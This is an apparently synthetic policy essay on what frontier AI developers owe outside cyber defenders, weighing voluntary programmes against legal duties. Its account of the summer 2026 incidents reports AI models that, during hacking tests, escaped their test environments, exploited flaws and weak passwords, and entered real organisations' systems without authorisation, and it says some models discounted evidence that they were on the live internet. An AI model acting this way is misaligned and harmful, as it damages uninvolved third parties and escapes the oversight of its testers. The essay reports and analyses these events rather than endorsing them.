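# What frontier AI developers owe outside cyber defenders: voluntary commitments and legal duties compared

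## What outside defenders ask of AI developers

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, the best known being OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. During 2026 their models became very good at finding flaws in software, and each company decides who may use its models for that work. Most of the people who have to repair the flaws work outside these companies and are called "defenders" here. They include security teams at banks and hospitals, staff at water utilities and public agencies, and the small, often unpaid groups that maintain open-source code, which anyone may read and reuse and which much commercial software depends on.

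Defenders, and many of the companies that sell to them, want developers to tell them about the flaws that the models find, help with the cost of fixing those flaws, and let them test their own systems against the strongest models before an attacker does. The questions are whether developers owe them any of this, and whether a company's promise is enough to secure it or a law is needed.

### From flaw to patch

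A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how a system is set up, that an attacker could use to get in, steal data or stop the system working. Removing one takes four steps, which different people carry out.

The first step is finding the flaw, which until recently was slow work for specialists: researchers at software makers and security firms, freelancers hoping for a reward, intelligence services and criminals. A flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about is called a zero-day, because the maker has had no days to fix it. A well-meaning finder normally follows coordinated disclosure, telling the maker privately and allowing time for a fix before publishing. The maker (or, for an open-source project, its maintainer) checks the report, works out the cause and writes a patch, a change to the software that removes the flaw. Finally, everyone who runs the software, often including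 hospitals and utilities, has to install the patch to be protected. This can take a long time, since a water company, for example, may be unable to restart a control system without interrupting supply. Meanwhile, attackers can look for the flaw by comparing the old code with the new.

A model that finds flaws cheaply speeds up the first step for attackers and defenders alike. The British minister Liz Kendall told business leaders in April 2026 that AI models were becoming able to do work that "previously required rare expertise", according to Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*. Once attackers find a flaw, they only need a way to exploit it, and models help with that too. Defenders still have to report the flaw, repair it and install the patch. So when searching gets cheaper, attackers gain at once, while defenders gain only as fast as they can complete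 those three steps. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that more than 99% of the vulnerabilities its Mythos Preview model had found did not yet have a patch. That figure dates from soon after the discoveries, and it probably reflects how fast the model found flaws more than any slackness among maintainers.

Defenders have some advantages. They can read their own code and settings, they can look for flaws before release, and models can write patches as well as find flaws. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, describes asking a publicly available model to check his personal website. It found 13 issues in about 15 minutes, many of them probably harmless on their own, and fixed them over the following hour. This was an easy case, because Brockman controlled every part of the site and no patient or pump depended on it staying up.

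The other advantage is time. Developers can keep their strongest models from the general public while defenders use them, but only until someone else releases a comparable model with open weights, meaning files that anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. Much of the urgency in this debate comes from that gap, because support that reaches a hospital after open-weight models have caught up is much less useful than the same support a few months earlier.

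### How capable the models had become by December 2026

The newest measurement, published on 1 December 2026, used Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI built with the American security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, helped review its security design. The network had real protections, and its builders had not planted a way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, gained control of the network's research section in every run they completed, with no human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, sums too small to deter a serious attacker.

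AISI listed many caveats. It had disabled the models' safeguards. The machines ran automated protection, but no human or AI was responding to alarms. One group of Windows security features was off for technical reasons, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The lack of responders seems the most important caveat, since 15 hours is a long time for a competent security team to miss an intruder. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks unaided, given the security practices his agency commonly finds. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports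 that he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. As recently as April, AISI was testing Anthropic's Claude on a small, weakly defended network.

OpenAI had reached a similar view of GPT-6 Astra when it released the model on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. By OpenAI's definition, a model reaches this level if it can find zero-days of all severity levels and develop working exploits for them, in many hardened real-world critical systems, without human intervention. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

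The testing firm Irregular, an outside evaluator, was more reserved. It scored GPT-6 Astra at 100% on its tasks in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, against 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw almost no change in the ability to evade detection (52% against 51%). Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. AISI's result for the same model three months later appears to conflict with this conclusion. However, the two evaluators used different targets and may well mean different things by "hardened", and AISI's network had the gaps just listed. Read cautiously, the results suggest that these models can defeat good ordinary security when nobody is watching, but there is still little evidence about how they perform against a well-staffed defence.

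The trend in AI cyber capability is clearer than its exact level. AISI tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete alone, measured by roughly how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months; by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. Two models released after that, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were well above both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Haigh expects open-weight models comparable to Astra during 2027.

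### The incidents of summer 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of the live systems behind its service. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no tampering with the models it hosts for the public. It did not know who was responsible and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

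Five days later OpenAI announced that the agent was its own. OpenAI (2026) said it had been testing the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, with their usual refusals reduced. The test environment was supposed to have no direct connection to the internet. The models got out by exploiting a zero-day in another company's software, then entered Hugging Face's systems to get the test answers. They also used exposed credentials to access four accounts on other services. OpenAI's security team noticed the unusual activity on its side, while Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion on its own.

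OpenAI then told the maker of the software about the zero-day and other flaws its models found during the review. It contributed to Hugging Face's written analysis of the incident and admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which gives vetted defenders models, or less restricted versions of models, that others cannot use. Hugging Face thus received shared findings and model access, two of the things defenders in general were asking for, after an OpenAI test had broken into its systems. Researchers and executives still wanted more, and at the end of July Fortune (2026) reported significant pressure on OpenAI to publish what it had learned.

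The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own records. On 30 July it reported that, in 141,006 test runs, it had found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a Claude model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the model needed no zero-day to escape, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment, had left the connection open. Its instructions stated that it had no internet access. The model then exploited basic weaknesses such as poor passwords. Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

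In July Anthropic described these events as closer to an operational failure than to a failure in the models' behaviour, but it withdrew that reading in September. By then it had found a fourth incident, from January 2026, and had widened its search to about 481 million transcripts without finding anything else as severe. After closer study, it concluded that the models had pursued the task recklessly and had shown biased reasoning by discounting evidence that they were on the real internet. The correction affects the choice of remedy. Better isolation of tests would address an operational failure, but a model that tends to press on regardless carries some of the risk into other settings. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing the model to attack anything.

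Like developers, AISI has lost control of a test. On 4 August it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of AISI's exercises. In this case, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

### The open letter of 27 August 2026

Four weeks after Anthropic's first disclosure, more than 100 organisations signed an open letter, published on OpenAI's website, calling for a worldwide effort on cyber defence. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* (Crellin, 2026) also lists Cisco, IBM, Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom. The letter is the fullest public list of what developers should do for outside defenders, and its signatories include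 the largest developers, several of which are among the companies able to do the most.

OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* sets out what four groups should do. Every organisation should treat cyber defence as an immediate priority for its leaders, fix its worst weaknesses and demand better security in what it buys and builds. Where patching would interrupt an essential service, it should use other protections and check that they work. Cybersecurity companies and technology partners should continuously test defences against frontier models and give operators of critical infrastructure (such as water, power and hospitals) practical help in deploying tools. Governments should coordinate, share threat intelligence, and pay for defence where essential services lack money or staff.

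The fourth group, frontier AI companies, should provide "responsible model access, significant funding, training, and hands-on support", above all to critical infrastructure defenders who are short of resources. They should also invest in authorised testing, private disclosure and verified fixes, and share tools, practical playbooks and credible threat assessments with governments, security partners and open-source maintainers. Some requests concern the developers' own products. Developers should build tools for monitoring and security, make AI agents traceable to someone accountable, and share good practice in continuous monitoring.

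Leaving aside the requests about products, the list comes down to three kinds of external defensive support.

- Sharing vulnerability findings. This means private disclosure to whoever can write the patch, preferably with a fix that someone has checked. A raw list of suspected flaws could make matters worse for a maintainer who has to verify each one, and Brockman makes a similar point about OpenAI's internal work, where simply producing more findings for humans to validate is something the company tries to avoid.
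- Funding defenders. Money can arrive as cash, as staff time and training, or as usage credits, which are free or discounted use of the developer's models counted at list price. Credits pay for searching. They do not pay the engineer who has to visit a pumping station and install something.
- Giving access for testing. A defender who can turn a frontier model on its own systems learns what an attacker with a similar model would find. The same access, in the wrong hands, is an attack tool, and so developers vet the applicants.

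The letter specifies no sums of money, and OpenAI's $1 billion pledge is separate from it. The signatories made no commitments and set no deadlines, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*. It is also unclear how much access they wanted. Axios summarised the request as access to the developers' most capable models during major cyber incidents, which would be a fairly definite obligation. The published wording, "responsible model access", is much looser, and a company could satisfy it by offering an older model after a long wait.

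The signatories also asked governments to speed up the expansion of trusted access programmes, even though companies run them. They probably did so because governments can hold up such programmes, and a developer willing to give access may still need permission. According to a notice on the page for Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company restored access for a set of American organisations after export controls on the earlier Mythos 5 were lifted.

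### From generosity to responsibility

Before July 2026, a developer that shared its models or findings seemed to be giving a gift, which others could praise or criticise as too small but had no right to demand. One example is Project Glasswing, the Anthropic programme that let selected technology companies and defenders use the Mythos models before the public could.

The incidents gave outsiders a different kind of argument, based on responsibility for harm. Hugging Face and the organisations that Claude models entered had not agreed to take part in any test. The developers ran the tests for their own purposes, and when the tests went wrong, they harmed other people's systems. We ordinarily hold someone responsible for such harm even without bad intent, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, strongly believed that OpenAI had none. The developers also knew things that the affected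 organisations did not. Anthropic held the transcripts showing what its models had done, and the two organisations it reached might never have learned of the incidents if it had not called them.

This argument clearly supports a duty to contain tests, notify those affected promptly and help them recover. It also supports reporting any vulnerability that a model has exploited. Officials drew at least the conclusion about containment. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the NCSC, responded that such systems need strong safeguards and real-time oversight from the outset, because detecting problems afterwards will not be enough. But the argument gives much weaker support to the idea that OpenAI should pay for the security of a small water utility that no OpenAI model has affected.

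That conclusion also requires the premise that developers increase the danger for everybody by building these models, even when their tests stay sealed. Brockman comes close to saying this. He treats the Hugging Face incident as a preview of what a typical attacker will be able to do within months, and concedes that OpenAI had underestimated its models' abilities in the real world. Yet he expects the threat to accelerate as other companies release open-weight models. If those models would arrive anyway, any one frontier developer adds a smaller share of the danger, and that share is hard to measure. Developers still have the models, the findings and the money, and can easily give help that anyone else would find hard to give. This is a respectable reason for saying that they should help, but it rests on their ability rather than their fault, and it also applies to rich governments and large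 software makers.

The evidence is also recent. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler observed that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern, but do show that the risk is no longer hypothetical. Later reports from Anthropic and AISI make a pattern more plausible. Still, all of these intrusions came from tests of hacking ability with safeguards removed or reduced, so they are weak evidence of what defenders should expect from the models ordinary customers use.

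### How binding a promise is

If developers do owe defenders some support, much depends on the form of the commitment. A company that signed the letter could do nothing and break no promise. The possible forms can be ranked by who can hold the company to its word and what it stands to lose. This ranking covers only enforcement, so a generous programme near the bottom may do more for defenders than a narrow legal duty near the top.

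1. A company's own programme. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations through verification programmes that it runs itself. It chooses who qualifies, and it can change the terms.
2. A joint pledge, in which several companies make a promise together in public. The August letter belongs here, as a weak specimen: it has the signatures without the specific undertakings. A company that ignores a pledge risks embarrassment, and perhaps the annoyance of the other signatories.
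3. A government-brokered framework, which a government designs and companies may join or leave. AISI has voluntary collaborations of this kind with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They mostly concern testing and research, so they show the form better than they show support for defenders.
4. A statutory duty, which a legislature imposes and a regulator or court can enforce. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was before the House of Lords in October 2026, is a duty still in the making. Ministers were considering whether to add the reporting of serious AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies AI and society, objected that the government's plans contained "no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Even the reporting rule, she noted, might apply only to the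 operators of essential services, the likely victims.
5. Liability, under which a court makes a developer pay for harm it has caused. A claim by Hugging Face against OpenAI would be the obvious example, and the incident was likely to raise questions about liability and disclosure standards, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. (Whether the law required anyone to report it is a separate matter.) Liability differs from the other rungs in that it operates after the damage. It can compensate a victim, and the prospect of it may make a developer more careful, but it gives a hospital no patch, no money and no model access beforehand.

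## The case for voluntary support

People who favour voluntary support mostly agree that defenders need help. They think developers will give more of it, and sooner, if governments do not order them to. The Trump administration takes this view, as does David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was the White House's AI and crypto "czar" until March 2026 and still advises the president. According to Lokmat Times, Sacks stressed in May that defenders should get the new models before attackers do, and argued that using AI to find and patch old bugs will leave systems stronger.

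The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, makes a narrower and more careful case for voluntary support. The developers' own positions are harder to classify because Anthropic and OpenAI run voluntary programmes but have also backed more government involvement than Sacks wanted.

### Speed

The best argument for voluntary support is that it can start quickly. After each advance, defenders have only a few months before open-weight models catch up. A company can open a programme within days, while a legislature may need years to pass a law, so defenders do better with a programme that exists now than with a legal duty that may come later.

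Events in spring 2026 show how quickly voluntary support can help defenders. Anthropic began sharing Mythos with selected organisations in April, and on 2 June it announced that it was expanding the group from roughly 50 to 200, according to A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* (2026). Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reported that it used Mythos to fix more security bugs in April than it had fixed in the previous 15 months, according to AEI, a Washington think tank. Firefox has experienced security engineers, so a project with two volunteers could not expect the same result, but no statute could have produced Mozilla's result by April.

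Officials add that rules would go out of date. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, warned in August that an overly prescriptive regime could be obsolete within 48 hours (CIO Dive, 2026). This may be true of a rule that names particular models or tests, but it is much less plausible for a duty to tell a maintainer about a flaw, because that duty would not change with what the models could do.

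Another weakness in the argument is that the defenders' lead is not a one-time event, since each new model opens a fresh gap. A law that took years to pass would already apply when the next model arrived, but a voluntary programme might not, because a company can end it as quickly as it began it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, complained in October 2025 that Washington is usually slow to act on major policy, but he was explaining why Anthropic had supported a binding Californian law, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

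### What developers know

Another argument is that developers, rather than officials, should decide who gets what support because they know things about their models that outsiders don't. Useful support has to match what a model can do, and only the company that trains the model can study it from the beginning. Even Sacks, who distrusts the developers' warnings, told them in a September post that "I don't see what you see in the lab"; Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes the post at length.

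Evidence from the Frontier Model Forum's own executive director weakens the first premise, because it shows that outsiders could roughly predict what new models would be able to do. In *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, Meserole (2026) argued that the abilities of Mythos and GPT-5.5 followed a trend that had been visible for years. Early in 2025, researchers forecast that the best score on a well-known software engineering benchmark would reach 87% by early 2026. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Mythos later reached 93%. In spring 2025, a university team found 15 zero-days using models then on the market.

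Outside defenders could not see which flaws a particular model had found or when its developer would release the model. This information is private, which is a reason to require developers to disclose it, since a duty to reveal what everyone already knows would achieve little.

A better objection is that governments may lack the staff to use what they receive, but this applies mainly to reviewing models before release. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) note that developers recently released six models in three months, and ask whether the Commerce Department's testing centre could review them all. A report about a software maker's own product can go to that company without passing through a federal tester.

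### What compulsion does to sharing

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes three activities that people often treat as one.

Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments, all of whom contribute and learn. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after a specific event, usually because a law requires it. Incident response is the urgent work of containing the damage and recovering. In the Hugging Face case, stopping the intruding agent was incident response. A notice to a regulator would have been incident reporting, and explaining to other developers how the models got out would be information sharing.

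The forum wants to keep them distinct because of how companies behave when they fear the consequences of speaking. Its argument runs like this:

1. Sharing depends on trust, since much of the useful material is early, uncertain and embarrassing.
2. A company that expects a penalty, a lawsuit or a lost commercial advantage from sharing will share less.
3. If joining a sharing scheme can trigger a duty to report, companies will expect exactly that.
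4. Sharing schemes should therefore stay separate from reporting duties, and should handle the near misses and minor anomalies that a reporting rule leaves out.

The forum also warns that setting a deadline too early produces unreliable reports, that a vague definition of "incident" makes serious cases hard to find among trivial ones, and that requiring reports does not ensure anyone is able to act on them. These warnings are sensible. The forum's second premise, that companies hold back information, is plausible, but the forum offers no measurement of how much they withhold.

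However, the forum gives advice on how to write mandatory incident reporting rules well. It does not argue against such rules, though some opponents of regulation would like it to, and a supporter of legal duties could accept nearly all of its advice.

Voluntary sharing also depends on law. Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on what companies may tell each other under antitrust and export control law, and on when the public could obtain information that companies give to agencies. A&O Shearman points out that protection from liability for wider sharing still depends partly on a 2015 cybersecurity statute that has repeatedly lapsed. Only a legislature can make that protection permanent, and a company that worries about lawsuits will share more readily if it does.

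In March 2025 the forum's members signed an agreement to share information about flaws in AI models, threats to those models and dangerous capabilities. The forum credits the agreement with concrete security improvements at those companies. So far only members take part, although the forum plans to admit other developers and to explore sharing with governments. A hospital, for example, receives no information directly through the agreement about flaws in its own software.

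### Good business

Sacks argues that developers have strong reasons of their own to prevent harm. They face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a truly damaging cyberattack, and customers already avoid models that behave unpredictably. After the Hugging Face incident, he wrote, it was "simply good business" to give up some raw power for reliability. If developers already gain from safety, the law adds little.

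Sacks objected to an approval process that would supersede product liability, which is itself law. His position is therefore that courts should hold developers accountable after damage occurs and leave the rest to markets. This view is coherent, but it does not support leaving developers entirely to their own choice.

The other difficulty is that these motives mainly encourage a developer to look after its own products. A developer loses customers if its model misbehaves, but it loses very little if an attacker uses another company's model to break into an unpatched control system at a small water utility that buys nothing from the developer. Concern for reputation gives developers some reason to help such outsiders, but mostly in ways that people notice. A large announcement may earn more credit than years of dull work on an obscure code library.

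That dull work also benefits everybody, including competitors that paid nothing. When money is short, this spending looks easy to cut. If rivals hold back, a company that keeps spending bears a cost they avoid. This matters even more when support involves delaying a release. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who favour early government access, concede that a developer that takes part ships later than one that does not.

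David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, noted in October that the time between model generations "is measured in weeks", and called the White House's voluntary safety accord "no substitute for hard law". President Trump had credited the same companies with "tremendous self-policing". Both remarks appear in the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls for the industry* (2026), where Sarah Myers West of the nonprofit AI Now goes further and argues that self-regulation has consistently failed. Her claim seems too sweeping when applied to defensive support, given what Mozilla did with Mythos. Incentives are still a concern, because Anthropic shared Mythos when the whole industry was watching and the company had few competitors at that level.

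### Rivals abroad

Sacks and the president most often argue against rules by pointing to China. They say that American rules slow American developers while Chinese developers ignore them, and that because the American lead is narrow, rules would hand it to China without making anyone safer.

In August Sacks attacked a proposed oversight body as a "DMV for AI", after the American vehicle-licensing offices known for their queues. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him as saying, "China's gonna win if we do this". He also predicted regulatory capture, in which the biggest companies would shape the rules to keep smaller ones out.

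Sacks's argument about queues is an argument against requiring approval before release. A duty to report flaws to maintainers, or to pay into a fund for defenders, would require money and staff time but need not delay any model, so someone could accept his argument and still favour those duties. The charge of capture applies to them more readily, because a costly duty burdens small companies most, though a threshold that exempts those companies would address much of the problem.

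The premise about delay is also a problem for voluntary programmes. If waiting a few weeks is enough to put American developers behind Chinese ones, it is presumably enough to put an American developer that cooperates behind one that doesn't. A rule that covers all American developers removes the disadvantage among them, but not the disadvantage against Chinese developers. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, hoped to explore a similar framework with China, but Sacks considers Chinese participation in any global agreement very unlikely.

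### The dispute over the June 2026 executive order

In May 2026 these arguments nearly stopped a scheme that was already voluntary. The White House had drafted an executive order under which developers could give the government their most capable models up to 90 days before release, so that agencies could test them and prepare defences. Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated support, according to Kahn's (2026) Fortune article, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*. Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already on their way to Washington.

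Officials had briefed Sacks that week and believed he could accept the order. He began raising concerns the night before the signing and called Trump in the morning. In the Politico report *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*, Cai, Haslett and Wendler (2026) give his reasons as officials and others familiar with the matter described them. Sacks told Trump that companies were already cooperating and that federal review would slow innovation and help China. He also feared that a voluntary process might become mandatory. Industry officials had separately pushed to cut the 90 days to 14.

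The Washington Post's account, reprinted as *Silicon override* (2026), also includes the drafters' replies to Sacks. He warned that reviews could delay small updates, and they answered that minor updates would not have to wait. He also warned that a later administration could abuse the system, and they answered that the order would not bind later administrations anyway. The second reply is correct but only partly reassuring. A future president could write a new order regardless, but a classified test and trained staff already in place would make that easier.

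Accounts differ on who else intervened. The Post reported last-minute calls from Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies also build advanced models. The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order* reports that Musk and Meta both said the conversations took place only after Trump had decided. Trump explained his decision by saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

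Trump signed a revised version, now Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. According to WIRED, senior aides had persuaded him that the administration could not put off a framework indefinitely, and executives at several of the largest AI companies had made the same point. The main change was from 90 days to 30. Sacks called this a "game changer" because developers could now take part without delaying their releases, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, judged in BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that Sacks had won a battle over delay but "lost the war", since Trump had signed practically the same document.

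The order also has a clause disclaiming licensing. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports, citing a source familiar with the talks, that Sacks and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council pushed for it. The leaked May draft already contained almost identical words, although some coverage presented the clause as new in June. Sacks had therefore objected to a draft that already disclaimed the licensing he feared.

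The clause is also weaker than its admirers suggest. Sacks wrote that the order "expressly forbids" a licensing regime, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). The clause in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* provides only that nothing in the section on frontier models shall "be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. This does not stop officials from imposing such a requirement under another law, and the order gives developers no right that they could enforce in court.

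Some parts of the scheme are not optional. The National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute objected that a developer cannot refuse this label, even if it declines to join the programme. A&O Shearman expects that the risk of official scrutiny and reputational damage may make participation almost compulsory in practice.

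The clause's narrow scope became clear ten days after the signing, when the Commerce Department issued a national-security directive cutting off foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic, which said it had about 90 minutes' warning, could not check its users' citizenship and so blocked everyone, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats' Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). The White House had reportedly also stopped Anthropic from widening access to the earlier Mythos model that spring.

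Sacks could fairly blame the government, rather than voluntary programmes, for both interruptions. But defenders who had built their work around those models still lost access to them, and neither Anthropic's promise nor the order's clause gave them any way to object.

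## The case for legal duties

The defenders who lost access to Anthropic's models in June could only wait to get it back. Supporters of legal duties want a regulator or a court to be able to act when support doesn't arrive, so that outside defenders don't have to rely only on a company's goodwill.

Many people now want binding rules for frontier AI, but most of them are not asking for duties to outside cyber defenders. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argued on 17 November that voluntary testing cannot replace government review, and his bill would make developers show their models to the National Security Agency before release. To protect hospitals and water systems, he instead wants more staff and money for CISA, the federal cyber defence agency, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds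 urged the administration in October to mandate safety standards and independent testing, according to CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026). A House bill from the same month covers AI for defending critical infrastructure but relies on voluntary standards, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

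Some security practitioners want AI companies to pay, but do not necessarily want a law requiring it. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, wants legislation to follow the June executive order, and OpenAI wants some duties made law. None of them makes a full case for requiring developers to help outside defenders, but together they make most of the arguments for it.

### Making those who create a risk pay for it

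The first argument is that people who impose a risk on others should bear its cost. By this principle, a factory that pollutes a river should pay for the damage, partly because that is fair and partly because the factory would otherwise pollute too much. If more capable models make attacks on a clinic more likely, the clinic has to spend more on security while the developer collects the revenue. A legal duty would shift some of that cost to the developer.

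Donald McFarlane, an adviser to the security firm Xcape, made a version of this argument about the open letter of August 2026. He saw a little of "industry identifies an emergency; government buys industry's solution" in the letter, and expected companies that believe in the emergency to spend substantial money of their own. John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, asked why the signatories don't give some security services free to towns that cannot afford them. Both comments appear in CPO Magazine's *OpenAI*. Many signatories have never trained a frontier model, so Strand's complaint is based as much on their ability to pay as on their part in causing the problem.

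Each developer can make the common objection that others would release open-weight models anyway. If we accept this from all of them, nobody is responsible for a danger they produced together.

The reply also assumes that open-weight models develop independently of the frontier. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said that the Chinese company Moonshot built its Kimi K3 model by distilling Anthropic's Fable, which means training on the stronger model's outputs. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites this as one case of a wider practice. Anthropic is a victim in that account and hardly deserves blame, but if Kratsios is right, some of the models that "would arrive anyway" arrive sooner because the frontier models exist.

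Jake Williams, of the advisory firm IANS Research, has a different reason to distrust claims that AI break-ins are inevitable. He told CPO Magazine that the AI companies have a conflict of interest because, having lost control of their own agents, they benefit if the public decides that such break-ins cannot be prevented.

The argument that developers should contribute because they create the risk is weakest on how much each should contribute. Each developer's share of the danger is hard to measure, so any contribution required by law would have to be based on a rough proxy such as revenue or computing power. This imprecision is a reason to keep the contribution modest, but it doesn't justify eliminating it.

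### Why a developer stops spending too early

The second argument needs no blame at all. A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to withhold from people who have not paid. A patch for a widely used open-source library is a good example. Once the maintainer publishes it, a rival's customers can install it as easily as anyone else. (Hands-on help for one hospital is different, because most of the benefit stays with that hospital and its patients.)

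Companies tend to spend too little on public goods because they pay the whole cost but receive only a small part of the benefit. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer can fund work to find and fix flaws in shared software in steps of $10 million. It starts with the most dangerous flaws, so each further $10 million prevents fewer losses. The developer's own benefit, from safer systems and customer loyalty, is worth 5% of the losses prevented.

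| Spending | Losses prevented for everyone | Developer recovers | Worth it for the developer? | Worth it for society? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $10m | $300m | $15m | Yes | Yes |
| Second $10m | $100m | $5m | No | Yes |
| Third $10m | $30m | $1.5m | No | Yes |
| Fourth $10m | $8m | $0.4m | No | No |

In general, if spending *C* prevents losses of *L* and the developer recovers a share *r*, society gains whenever *L* is greater than *C*, but the developer gains only when *rL* is greater than *C*. With *r* at 5%, the spending has to prevent losses of more than 20 times its cost before the developer gains. This developer therefore stops at $10 million, although another $20 million would have prevented $130 million of losses, a net gain to society of $110 million. Generous programmes such as Glasswing therefore don't prove that developers do enough, because a company acting purely in its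 own interest would still pay for the first row.

Liability changes the result by raising the developer's share of the losses. Suppose courts made it pay a further 15% of the losses it failed to prevent. Its stake would rise to 20%, so the second $10 million would save it $20 million, and it would spend the money. It still wouldn't spend the third $10 million, which would save it only $6 million. To justify that spending, its stake would have to exceed one-third. Real liability probably falls well short of this, because a court has to connect a particular attack to a particular model, and a utility attacked with someone else's open-weight model has no claim against OpenAI.

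Reputation works differently because it depends on what people notice. If good publicity is worth $6 million for each round of spending, the developer gains $11 million from the second round and goes ahead. If public attention fades and the publicity is worth only $2 million, the developer stops again. If a well-staged announcement is worth $10 million, the developer will even pay for the fourth round, which prevents less damage than it costs.

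Suppose there are five such developers, each recovering 5%. If they split the second $10 million equally, each pays $2 million and gets back $5 million. But if one refuses and the other four go ahead, it still gets its $5 million without paying, so each has a reason to wait for the rest. A law that makes all five contribute would leave each of them $3 million better off, so a developer might sensibly ask for a rule that binds itself. Together the five would recover only $7.5 million of the third $10 million, so even a perfect industry agreement would leave it unspent.

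Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI make the same competitive argument about safety in general. They say common standards would keep careful developers from falling behind, and OpenAI says that pausing work on its most capable models in September hurt it competitively, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Nadya Bliss, who co-wrote a paper on AI and cybersecurity for the US National Academies, draws a similar lesson from the early internet. She expects security to keep getting less attention than new capabilities unless incentives reward it, Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* reports.

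Governments usually fund undersupplied public goods through taxation, so the cost-benefit arithmetic does not show that AI developers in particular should pay. Supporters of a legal duty also need to argue that developers should pay because they create the risk. The case is easiest to make for a duty to report serious flaws that a model has found. The developer has already paid for the search, and checking and reporting a flaw costs little compared with the losses that a patch could prevent.

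### When a promise runs out

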